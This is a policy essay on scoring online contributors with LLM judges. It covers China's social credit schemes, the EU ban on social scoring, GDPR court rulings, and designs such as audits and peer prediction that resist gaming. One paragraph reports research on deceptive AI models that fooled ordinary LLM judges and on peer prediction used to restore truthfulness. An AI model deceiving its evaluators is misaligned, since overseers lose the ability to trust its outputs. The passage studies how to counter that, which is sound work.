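Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, divides social credit into three largely distinct systems: the central bank's financial credit reports, regulators' records of who follows the rules, and propaganda campaigns for honesty (quoted in Backer, 2024).

The courts' blacklist is the scheme that hits individuals hardest. Judges use it against people who evade a court judgment in bad faith, for example by hiding money they owe. People on the list can't fly, take high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Beijing Review, a state magazine, also mentions limits on employment and financial services. The travel ban makes some sense, since a debtor who says he cannot pay should not be spending money on flights. But the list can also punish people for what they write. In 2017 the journalist Liu Hu, who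 had reported on corruption, could not buy a plane ticket because a court had listed him after a defamation case.

Unlike people on the blacklist, companies do have scores. *Comprehensive Score* (Zumholz, 2025) describes regional ratings that combine a company's official penalties, blacklist entries, and tax and environmental grades. China is now unifying these evaluations under a plan that the State Council, its cabinet, issued this year (reproduced in Backer, 2026). Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports that the plan will bring common rules and standard channels for publishing the results. Companies can also apply to have negative records removed, under rules that took effect on 1 April 2026, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*.

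Some local governments have run pilots closer to the popular picture of social credit. Residents who choose to join collect points, and a good score brings benefits such as cheaper bus fares or library loans without a deposit.

The popular picture has some basis in the early plans. The legal scholar Backer (2025), in *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, writes that these plans seemed to aim at linked systems whose scores would affect many areas of life. In his account, officials then fought over who would control the data, the algorithms and the punishments, and the project broke into smaller parts. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, also finds that the vision often did not match reality.

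In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued guidelines, which Backer translates. They allow local governments to score individuals, but only to guide rewards, and they forbid the use of private information. Any penalty that reduces someone's rights needs a basis in law or regulations. People who correct their behaviour must come off the lists promptly. The guidelines also warn against the spread and abuse of credit penalties. In December 2020, according to China Justice Observer, the State Council had already issued opinions meant to prevent such abuse, which were probably not enough.

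The same guidelines call for extending credit management to lawyers, doctors, teachers and people who work through online platforms, and for a new blacklist covering the internet. According to Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025), there is still no comprehensive score, but no better protection from state control either. A national law might settle what officials may record and punish, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. Until it passes, much depends on local rules such as the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Social Credit* (2025), which define social credit by whether people and organisations meet their obligations.

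### Scores for writers on Chinese platforms

The closest Chinese parallel to a contributor score comes from companies. In October 2018, the question-and-answer site Zhihu gave all its users a credit score, called "salt value" in Chinese. The score was private and depended on users' behavior on the site, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhihu, where people in China go to ask questions and get answers*. The marketing firm Sinorbis lists five components, including credibility based on degrees and work experience. An expert without a degree would therefore start at a disadvantage, however good her answers were.

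Zhihu wanted to show that it cared about quality while users were complaining about advertisements. It was also under pressure from the state, which had ordered app stores that spring to remove Zhihu for a week because it had not done enough against "illicit information" (TechNode, 2018). A score introduced under such pressure may serve the regulator as well as the readers.

Weibo, a microblogging site, introduced user credit in 2012. Users started with 80 points and lost some for breaking the rules, such as by spreading what the site considered rumours. Weibo put a visible low-credit label on accounts that fell below 60 and closed those that reached zero. Such a score measures obedience to the site's rules more than good writing. Since Chinese platforms restrict political speech, the score also gives people a reason to keep quiet about politics.

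The 2025 guidelines could make such scores harder to escape. They call for platforms to set up joint restrictions, so that a user who is dishonest on one platform faces limits on others. The passage is mainly about merchants, but it also calls for stronger credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online writers. If platforms applied joint restrictions to writers too, a writer with a low score on Zhihu could not simply start again on Weibo.

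### What makes such a score worrying

The Chinese schemes show that a system's use of scores is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A debtor on the blacklist can't take a plane, even though the blacklist doesn't assign scores. A resident who misses a discount on bus fares because of a low score loses little.

A contributor score does more harm the longer it lasts and the more areas of life it affects. It already carries over from one post to the next, and the harm is greater if it also counts in areas unrelated to the writing, such as housing or travel. The harm is also greater if contributors can't appeal errors or leave a system with unfair rules. Scoring can also discourage dissent if people believe an unpopular opinion will lower their score, even if it won't.

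These features reinforce one another. Suppose an AI judge wrongly gives a programmer low marks for a month. If the score resets each month, she loses a little money. If it counts for five years and employers can see it, the same error could lose her a job in a city where nobody has heard of the forum, and she might never learn why.

### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since 2 February 2025, under Article 5(1)(c). The European Commission published guidelines on the ban that month, which Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* describes as non-binding. The ban applies only to practices that meet all of the following conditions.

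The ban applies only if someone sells or uses an AI system that evaluates or classifies people. The result can be a number, a ranking or a label. The ban can still apply when human judgment plays a part, as long as the AI's output is important enough to the final decision. Scores for companies are generally exempt, so most of China's corporate ratings would fall outside the ban.

The ban applies only if the evaluation covers "a certain period of time". The Commission takes this to exclude a one-off rating based on a very specific context, but warns against using this condition to get around the ban.

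The evaluation must also be based on social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Both terms are broad. Social behaviour includes how people act when using a service, and personal characteristics include interests, reliability and performance at work.

The score must then lead to worse treatment, or be capable of doing so. It is enough that the person is treated less favourably than others, even if they suffer no particular harm. Rewards can count too, because a benefit for some people can leave others worse off.

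Finally, the bad treatment must occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, or both. One of the Commission's examples is a city that withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents partly because they returned library books late or did too little volunteering. An online shop that gives faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods is acceptable, because the reward fits the behaviour and everyone else can still use the normal procedure.

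The example of the city resembles the popular picture of China, and legal scholars disagree about how much that picture shaped the ban. The first draft, from 2021, applied only to public authorities that scored people's "trustworthiness", a word closely associated with social credit. The final version dropped both restrictions, so it also covers companies. The usual explanation is that lawmakers realised companies could do the same damage. Another is that they noticed the system they feared did not exist in China and turned to problems at home, such as European governments using algorithms to look for welfare fraud.

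Critics argue that the ban is bound to be vague about real systems because it was written against an imagined one. If a ride-hailing company offers its best-rated drivers the most profitable trips, for example, the other drivers get worse trips because of their scores. A broad reading of the ban would cover this and many other ordinary ratings, while a narrow reading would prohibit almost nothing. The ban could still be useful, because it would apply if a company built the kind of system that China did not.

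### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already limits what companies can do with scores. Article 22 generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies that sell scores used to argue that this rule didn't cover them because their customers made the decisions.

The EU's highest court rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score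 is too low.

The court wanted to ensure that people could get an explanation of their scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Automated decisions are still legal if a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people reach a human, give their side and contest the result. Regulators have begun to apply the ruling. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen.

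In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU later clarified what a person is entitled to know. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the explanation must let the customer understand which of her data the company used and how. It suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

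A forum could meet this standard quite well without relying on the LLM's stated reasons. It can change one thing in an answer, have the LLM grade it again, and tell the writer, for example, that two more sources would have raised her score from 7 to 8. But she could use the same information to game the score. Kaito kept its formula secret, but an EU forum whose automated scores seriously affected people's income could not simply do the same.

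### One score, three uses

The guidelines on social scoring give no example of scores for writing, so any answer has to come from applying the conditions. The table applies them to a hidden quality score, a contributor score that sets pay on one forum, and the same contributor score sold to employers or AI companies.

| Condition | Hidden score for one text | Contributor score sets pay on one forum | Score sold to employers | Score sold to AI companies |
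|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluates a person | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Over a period of time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Based on behaviour or personal characteristics | Doubtful | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Leads to worse treatment | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if it affects hiring | Depends on the use |
| In an unrelated context | No | No, if it uses only forum data | Depends on the job | Doubtful |
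| Unjustified or disproportionate | Unlikely | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |
| Banned? | Almost certainly not | Probably not | For some jobs, probably | Probably not for choosing texts |

A filter that scores a single web page rates the text once and has no further effect on the writer. She may object to being left out of the training set, but she will usually never find out. This changes if the filter also considers her earlier posts, because it is then using a contributor score.

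A score that sets pay on one forum meets more of the conditions. The Commission exempts user ratings that a site simply adds up, so ordinary karma is exempt, but grades from an AI are not. Performance at work counts as a personal characteristic under this law, so it is a weak defence to say that the score rates a person's work and not the person. A better defence relies on the last two conditions, because the forum uses its own data to pay its own contributors, and paying more for better answers is hardly unjust.

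How the forum turns scores into money could still be unfair to writers. Paying ten cents a point seems proportionate. But if the forum instead stopped paying anyone whose average fell below 6 and made them wait a year, a writer averaging 5.9 would lose a year's income from the forum while one averaging 6.1 would lose nothing, even though the difference between them is probably smaller than the judge's error. Lower pay would also be harder to justify if the judge were biased against first-person writing or second-language writers. If a regulator asked, the forum would have to show that it treated writers fairly.

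The GDPR might apply to the pay score even if the ban does not. For someone who earns a living on the forum, a fully automated pay cut probably counts as a serious effect. Small sums are not necessarily exempt, since the Austrian phone contract was worth only €10 a month. If the effect is serious, the forum would need a legal ground for the automated decision and, in most cases, a human who can review it.

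Selling the score to employers makes the biggest difference to whether it becomes social credit. The Commission explicitly covers cases where one organisation produces a score and another uses it, so that separation doesn't matter. The main question is whether the job is related to the writing. A software company that looks at a programmer's score for answers about databases is using relevant information, much as if it read her code, but a hospital that uses the same score to choose between nurses is not. A bank hiring an analyst is a harder case. It could argue that clear, careful answers about databases predict clear, careful reports, and it might even have statistics to prove it. But a correlation does not settle whether people should have to accept that what they write in their free time will count at work. The guidelines object to making job opportunities depend on social media activity,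 though their example is a government that rates citizens' whole lives.

After the SCHUFA ruling, the forum could not leave responsibility to the employer. The forum's calculation is probably itself an automated decision if companies reject nearly everyone below a certain score, but probably not if recruiters only glance at the score before reading an application. Sellers would therefore have a reason to say their scores are merely informative, and regulators would have to find out how employers use them.

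AI companies could use a contributor score to give more weight to high scorers' texts when they assemble a training set, which would hardly affect the writers. They could also use it to decide whom to pay for writing new training data. That resembles hiring, but the work is close to what the score measured, so the score would probably still be used in a related context. The greater risk is that if all the big AI companies bought scores from one supplier, a mistake by that supplier could shut someone out of this kind of work altogether.

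### Conformity and the freedom to leave

The law deals mostly with how people are treated after they are scored. Critics of contributor scores also worry that people will work out beforehand what the model scores highly and write that. Someone with a strange but correct theory may leave it out to avoid losing points. If the next model is trained on these contributions, the scoring model's preferences will look like a consensus in the training data.

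Some conformity is good, such as programmers testing their fixes or lorry drivers obeying speed limits. The same pressure becomes a problem when it applies to opinions. An LLM judge usually gives one grade for the whole text, so a writer can't tell whether she lost points for weak evidence or for an unpopular conclusion, and she may drop the conclusion to be safe.

There is little direct evidence of self-censorship under AI scores. The studies by Goergen and colleagues examined how people describe themselves to an AI, not which opinions they express, and the Twitch streamer who avoids politics for sponsors is a single case. The evidence about surveillance is somewhat better. The legal scholar Jon Penney reported in 2016 that page views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when the public learned how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring.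 These readers were not being scored, and the study measured reading rather than writing, but they apparently avoided legal material because someone might be watching.

The missing evidence would be hard to get from China, because a Weibo user who says nothing about politics may be worried about her credit points, censors, her employer or the police. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to compare people who face the same censorship, some with a score and some without.

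Defenders of contributor scores reply that a forum has less power over people than a state does. Nobody has to post on a forum, and someone who dislikes the judge can go elsewhere or publish on her own site. A state can stop a debtor from boarding a train, while a forum can only pay a contributor less for her next answer. They also say that the scores rate a person's work rather than her whole life. Editors, teachers and employers judge writing all the time, and a 6 for an answer about databases doesn't measure the writer's worth as a citizen.

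This is a good defence of a score that stays on one forum. It weakens as the score spreads beyond that forum, because leaving the forum no longer means leaving the score behind. Measures against cheating can also weaken it. If a forum checks who owns each account to prevent false-name attacks, an honest writer with a low score can't start again under a new name.

A forum might try to solve this by letting writers choose whether to show their scores to employers, but employers can draw conclusions from a hidden score. Suppose four equally common groups of writers have scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3. If nobody shows a score, an employer will assume the average, which is 6. Writers with a 9 or a 7 do better by showing theirs. The employer now assumes that anyone who hides a score has a 5 or a 3, or 4 on average, so writers with a 5 show theirs too. Only writers with a 3 are left hiding their scores,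 so the employer can infer what those scores are. In practice, some people would show no score on principle or because they had never used the forum, so employers couldn't be sure that a missing score was low. But as more applicants show their scores, fewer employers will believe these explanations.

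## Which designs make such scores safer, and what do they cost?

A forum can take several measures to make its scores harder to game and to limit the harm that wrong scores do to writers. Most of the evidence comes from theory, simulations and small experiments. Some measures also undermine one another.

### Keeping the judge secret or changing it

The simplest defence against gaming is to hide how the judge works, as Kaito and Reddit did. Hardt and colleagues warned that outsiders could work out a hidden rule from its decisions, and Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated how quickly this could happen. In their simulation, people shared the results of their attempts to get past a hidden decision tree, a classifier made of yes-or-no questions. On credit card fraud data, 100 shared results were enough to eliminate the benefit of secrecy.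 An LLM judge is far more complicated and would take longer to learn, but a busy forum produces far more than 100 scores.

Secrecy also hurts honest writers, who can't learn what better work looks like or check the judge for bias. It can hurt the company too. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that when a rule is secret, people learn it as best they can and game it anyway. This can lead to extra errors, which the paper calls the "price of opacity".

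Geary and Gouk suggest publishing two different judges and choosing between them at random for each case. Suppose a post that passes earns $10, and fooling each judge takes a separate $6 worth of effort. With one known judge, gaming makes a $4 profit. If a coin toss picks the judge, preparing for one earns $5 on average for $6 of effort, and preparing for both earns $10 for $12 of effort, so gaming loses money either way. But if fooling each judge takes only $4 of effort, preparing for both makes a $2 profit.

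Choosing a classifier at random helps only when gaming is neither very easy nor very hard. Within that range, it raised accuracy by up to 8 to 15 percentage points on three datasets about houses, loans and card fraud, and using more than two classifiers added little. Restyling a post with a chatbot may be too easy for this to help. The forum would also have to score each post only once, or writers could resubmit until they got the judge they had prepared for. Two equally good posts could also earn different amounts by chance, which is hard to justify to the writer who earned less.

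A forum could instead replace its judge every few months. Writers who game the scores would have to find new tricks each time, but honest writers' incomes would also rise or fall whenever the new judge gave higher scores to a different kind of text.

### Using several judges

A trick that fools one LLM may not fool another, so a forum could combine several judges' grades. But like forum voters, different LLMs share some of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by giving five small open models two different prompts each, then had them pick the better of two answers. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21 on average. By the formula that applies to forum voters, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

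Stronger models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a similar result by Kohli, in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

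Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but in tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three from Google. Adding five small, weaker models to six leading ones helped more, making the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone on one dataset (91.5 against 93.3 per cent), though more accurate on a harder one (71.3 against 68.0 per cent).

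A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

A forum could send posts to a human whenever the judges disagree, but this would miss errors that all the judges share, such as overrating headings. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that shared errors shift the average without causing any disagreement.

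The study by Hossain and colleagues and the one on Colombian law measured mistakes on ordinary material, not on texts written to fool a panel. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result supports guarding against gaming with a second measure that has to be fooled in a different way, such as running a database fix on a test server, though this costs more than another prompt.

### Random audits

Human auditors who check a random sample of posts may catch tricks that every AI judge misses. But they deter gaming only if getting caught is expensive enough. Suppose a gamed post earns $10 and the forum catches 5 per cent of such posts. If it cancels the payment and adds a fine of F, the average gain from gaming is

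0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × F

This stays positive until F reaches $190, so the fine must be higher than that. With no fine, the gamer makes an average of $9.50 a post. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the general rule that the chance of getting caught, multiplied by everything the gamer would lose, must at least equal the gain. Here that is 5 per cent of $200, or $10.

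If the forum caught half of all gamed posts, a fine of just over $10 would be enough. The choice matters to honest writers because auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors recognise all gaming in the posts they check but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the honest ones, and an honest writer publishes 100 posts a year. Her average loss is about $20 a year under either policy. With rare checks and large fines, about one honest writer in ten loses $200 or more and the rest lose nothing. With frequent checks and small fines, about two in three lose something, usually $20 or $40.

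Rare checks are cheaper for the forum, which pays the auditors but doesn't bear the harm to people it wrongly fines. In the model, such a forum sets the highest fine it can and checks as rarely as possible, while the best mix for everyone has more checks and lower fines. Once checks are frequent enough to make gaming unprofitable, further checks only hurt honest people.

Audits can also improve the score itself. "I ran this on a live server" is a good sign in an honest post, but anyone can type it, so without audits the judge has to give it little or no credit. If the forum sometimes asks for the server log, the judge can count the claim. According to *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), good audit policies are much easier to find when everyone above a fixed score gets the reward than when only the top few do, so a leaderboard like Kaito's would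 be a hard case.

### Deposits and slowly earned standing

The $190 fine does not deter someone with a new pseudonymous account, who can abandon it and open another. The forum could require a $190 deposit from every new member, but few people would put down that much to earn $10 for one answer, and many could not afford to. Friedman and Resnick (2001) make the same objection to entry fees in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, because such fees exclude people who expect to gain little from taking part.

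The alternative is to let newcomers earn trust slowly, which Friedman and Resnick call paying their dues. In their model, people meet strangers, can cooperate or cheat, and can change names whenever they like. If a few players are malicious, or people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers. Letting people change names freely therefore means accepting some unfairness to newcomers.

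Newcomers could also build up a deposit from their earnings. Suppose the forum pays for posts in batches of 20, worth $200, and cancels the whole payment if an audit finds gaming. If it checks each post with 5 per cent probability, an account that games all 20 escapes 36 per cent of the time and makes about $72 on average. The forum would do better to check exactly one randomly chosen post per batch, which takes no more work. An account that games every post then always loses the whole payment. One that games 5 of its 20 posts loses it a quarter of the time, so it averages $150, which is what its 15 honest posts are worth.

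This arrangement is hard on honest newcomers. They earn nothing until their twentieth post, and one mistake by an auditor costs them $200. A programmer with only one excellent answer to give would never be paid.

Friedman and Resnick also propose a way to stop people from starting over without publishing their names. An outside organisation would give each person one permanent pseudonym for each forum or group of forums, and encryption would keep it separate from their identity. This would also stop contributors from splitting their data among several accounts, which clustering similar texts could not do. But the organisation would have to prevent anyone from registering twice, and a writer with an unfairly bad record could not escape it.

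### Peer prediction

Forum members who try out a fix know whether it worked for them. With peer prediction, the forum can pay them for honest reports even though it can't check those reports. The forum uses each report to update its forecast of what another tester will report, and bases the pay on how accurate that forecast turns out to be.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) illustrates the method with product ratings, but the same numbers can be applied to database fixes. Suppose half of all fixes are good, and that a good fix works for 85 per cent of testers and a bad one for 45 per cent. If a fix fails for one tester, it is more likely to be bad, but it still has a 54 per cent chance of working for the next tester. If the forum paid testers only for agreeing with each other, the first tester would therefore earn more on average by falsely reporting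 that the fix worked.

Peer prediction removes this temptation. The forum forecasts a 54 per cent chance that the next tester will report "worked" if she reports "failed", and a 71 per cent chance if she reports "worked". In one version, once the next tester has reported, the forum pays her the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that report, plus a constant, here $2, to keep her pay positive.

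| Her report | Pay if the next tester reports "worked" | Pay if the next tester reports "failed" | Her average pay if the fix failed for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | $1.38 | $1.22 | $1.31 |
| "Worked" | $1.66 | $0.76 | $1.25 |

Honesty earns her six cents more on average, and the forum can widen the gap by multiplying all the payments. But honesty is her best choice only if she expects the next tester to be honest, her own result changes what others are likely to report, and she shares the forum's starting assumptions about how many fixes are good.

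The table also shows how testers could collude. If they all agree to report "worked" whatever happens, each earns $1.66 every time, while honest testers average about $1.37. A person with several accounts can do this without trusting anyone else. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the second tester at random after the reports are in, and looking for suspicious patterns.

*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports the first controlled online experiment on such payments. Participants quickly settled on false reports that paid more, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). They were honest more often when their pay was fixed. However, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that the task took so little effort that there was hardly any work to reward, and that nobody had told the participants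 that honesty could pay.

Later versions reward two people for agreeing about the same question and subtract a penalty if they agree just as often across different questions, so someone who always reports "worked" earns nothing on average. Chatbots create a new problem because workers who copy from them agree on each question without doing any work. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting answers from an LLM and rewarding only the agreement that those answers can't explain. In tests with simulated cheating, this worked well against copying and guessing. People who do the work and then mix in a chatbot's answers are harder to catch, and stopping them may take many checks against known answers.

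Researchers have also used LLMs to extend peer prediction to free text. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) score a review by how much it helps an LLM predict somebody else's review of the same thing. A stricter version counts only how much the review helps beyond a summary, such as a paper's abstract. In a test on machine-learning conference reviews, human-written reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Newer models might narrow or close the gap with human reviewers.

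In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to AI models. Harmful training had made a model with 8 billion parameters less truthful, and they restored most of the lost truthfulness using rewards computed by a model about a sixtieth of its size. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times larger, while peer prediction worked better as the gap in size grew. But all the participants were models, and the experiment on people was much less successful.

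Peer prediction works better for scoring the people who test a fix than for scoring the programmer who wrote it, because it needs at least two people with information about the same thing. It can also undervalue originality. If only one tester notices a rare bug, her report does little to predict anyone else's.

### Paying later, or giving only advice

A forum can avoid judging a text by its style if it waits to see whether the text proves useful. For a database fix, it could count how many people confirm after three months that the fix still works. Suppose a fix that works earns its author $10 and one that fails costs the author $5. Someone who posts untested chatbot answers that work 30 per cent of the time then loses an average of 50 cents per answer, so posting more of them increases the loss. Tested fixes that work 90 per cent of the time earn an average of $8.50 each. But to collect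 the $5, the forum again needs a deposit or held-back pay.

Miller and colleagues point out that such outcomes may come too late to motivate people. Delayed pay also favours writers who can afford to wait. Posts on popular topics get more confirmations than posts on obscure ones. Confirmations can be false, so the forum has to audit them too. Attribution scores could in principle replace confirmations, but they are still too noisy to measure the value of a single post.

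A forum could also drop the reward and use the judge only to give writers private comments on their drafts. Only the writer would see any score. The writing assistant that Gordon built for the Effective Altruism Forum is close to this design. Writers would gain nothing by gaming the advice, and nobody could use it to rank them. If the comments included no score, writers would also have none to show to employers or hide from them.

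Private advice works only if the forum and AI developers don't use the same judge to rank posts or choose training data. Otherwise, writers can use the advice to practise gaming that judge. Private advice may also push writers towards whatever the judge scores highly, and it does little about the shortage of human contributions because it doesn't pay anyone.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong score

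Even a well-designed judge will sometimes be wrong. A forum can limit the harm by scoring texts without keeping a running total for their authors. A wrong grade then costs a writer one payment and doesn't affect her next post. But the forum can't average out the judge's random errors across an author's posts, and people who game the score have no accumulated standing to lose.

If the forum keeps contributor scores, it can let old grades fade. If each grade's weight halves every three months, then after a year an unfair grade counts only one sixteenth as much as a new one. A good grade fades just as fast, which hurts writers who take a year off because of illness or a new baby. Fading also weakens audits, because someone who gets caught can wait until the penalty fades.

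Purpose limits would forbid using the score for hiring, lending or anything else outside the forum. A contract can set these limits, but a new owner may want to change the terms. Separate pseudonyms for each forum add a technical barrier, since an employer who buys the scores can't easily match them to job applicants. Employers can still ask applicants to reveal their pseudonyms.

Appeals require people to review them. If a forum graded 100,000 posts a month, writers appealed against 2 per cent of the grades and each appeal took 15 minutes, the work would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. Appeals would correct only grades that were too low, because writers wouldn't appeal against grades that were too high. The forum would still need random audits to find the inflated grades.

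Writers can hardly appeal a grade without knowing the reasons for it, but those reasons also help people game the score. In Geary and Gouk's simulation, people learned the hidden rule from acceptances and rejections alone, and an explanation gives away much more. A forum could explain grades only after a post is final, so that nobody could use the explanation to revise it. Someone with 50 accounts could still collect 50 explanations and use them for the next post. Limiting each person to one account would prevent this, but somebody would have to check who people are. Friedman and Resnick mention whistle-blowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised diseases among those who benefit from anonymity. Even with a separate pseudonym for each forum, these people would have to trust whoever checked their identity.
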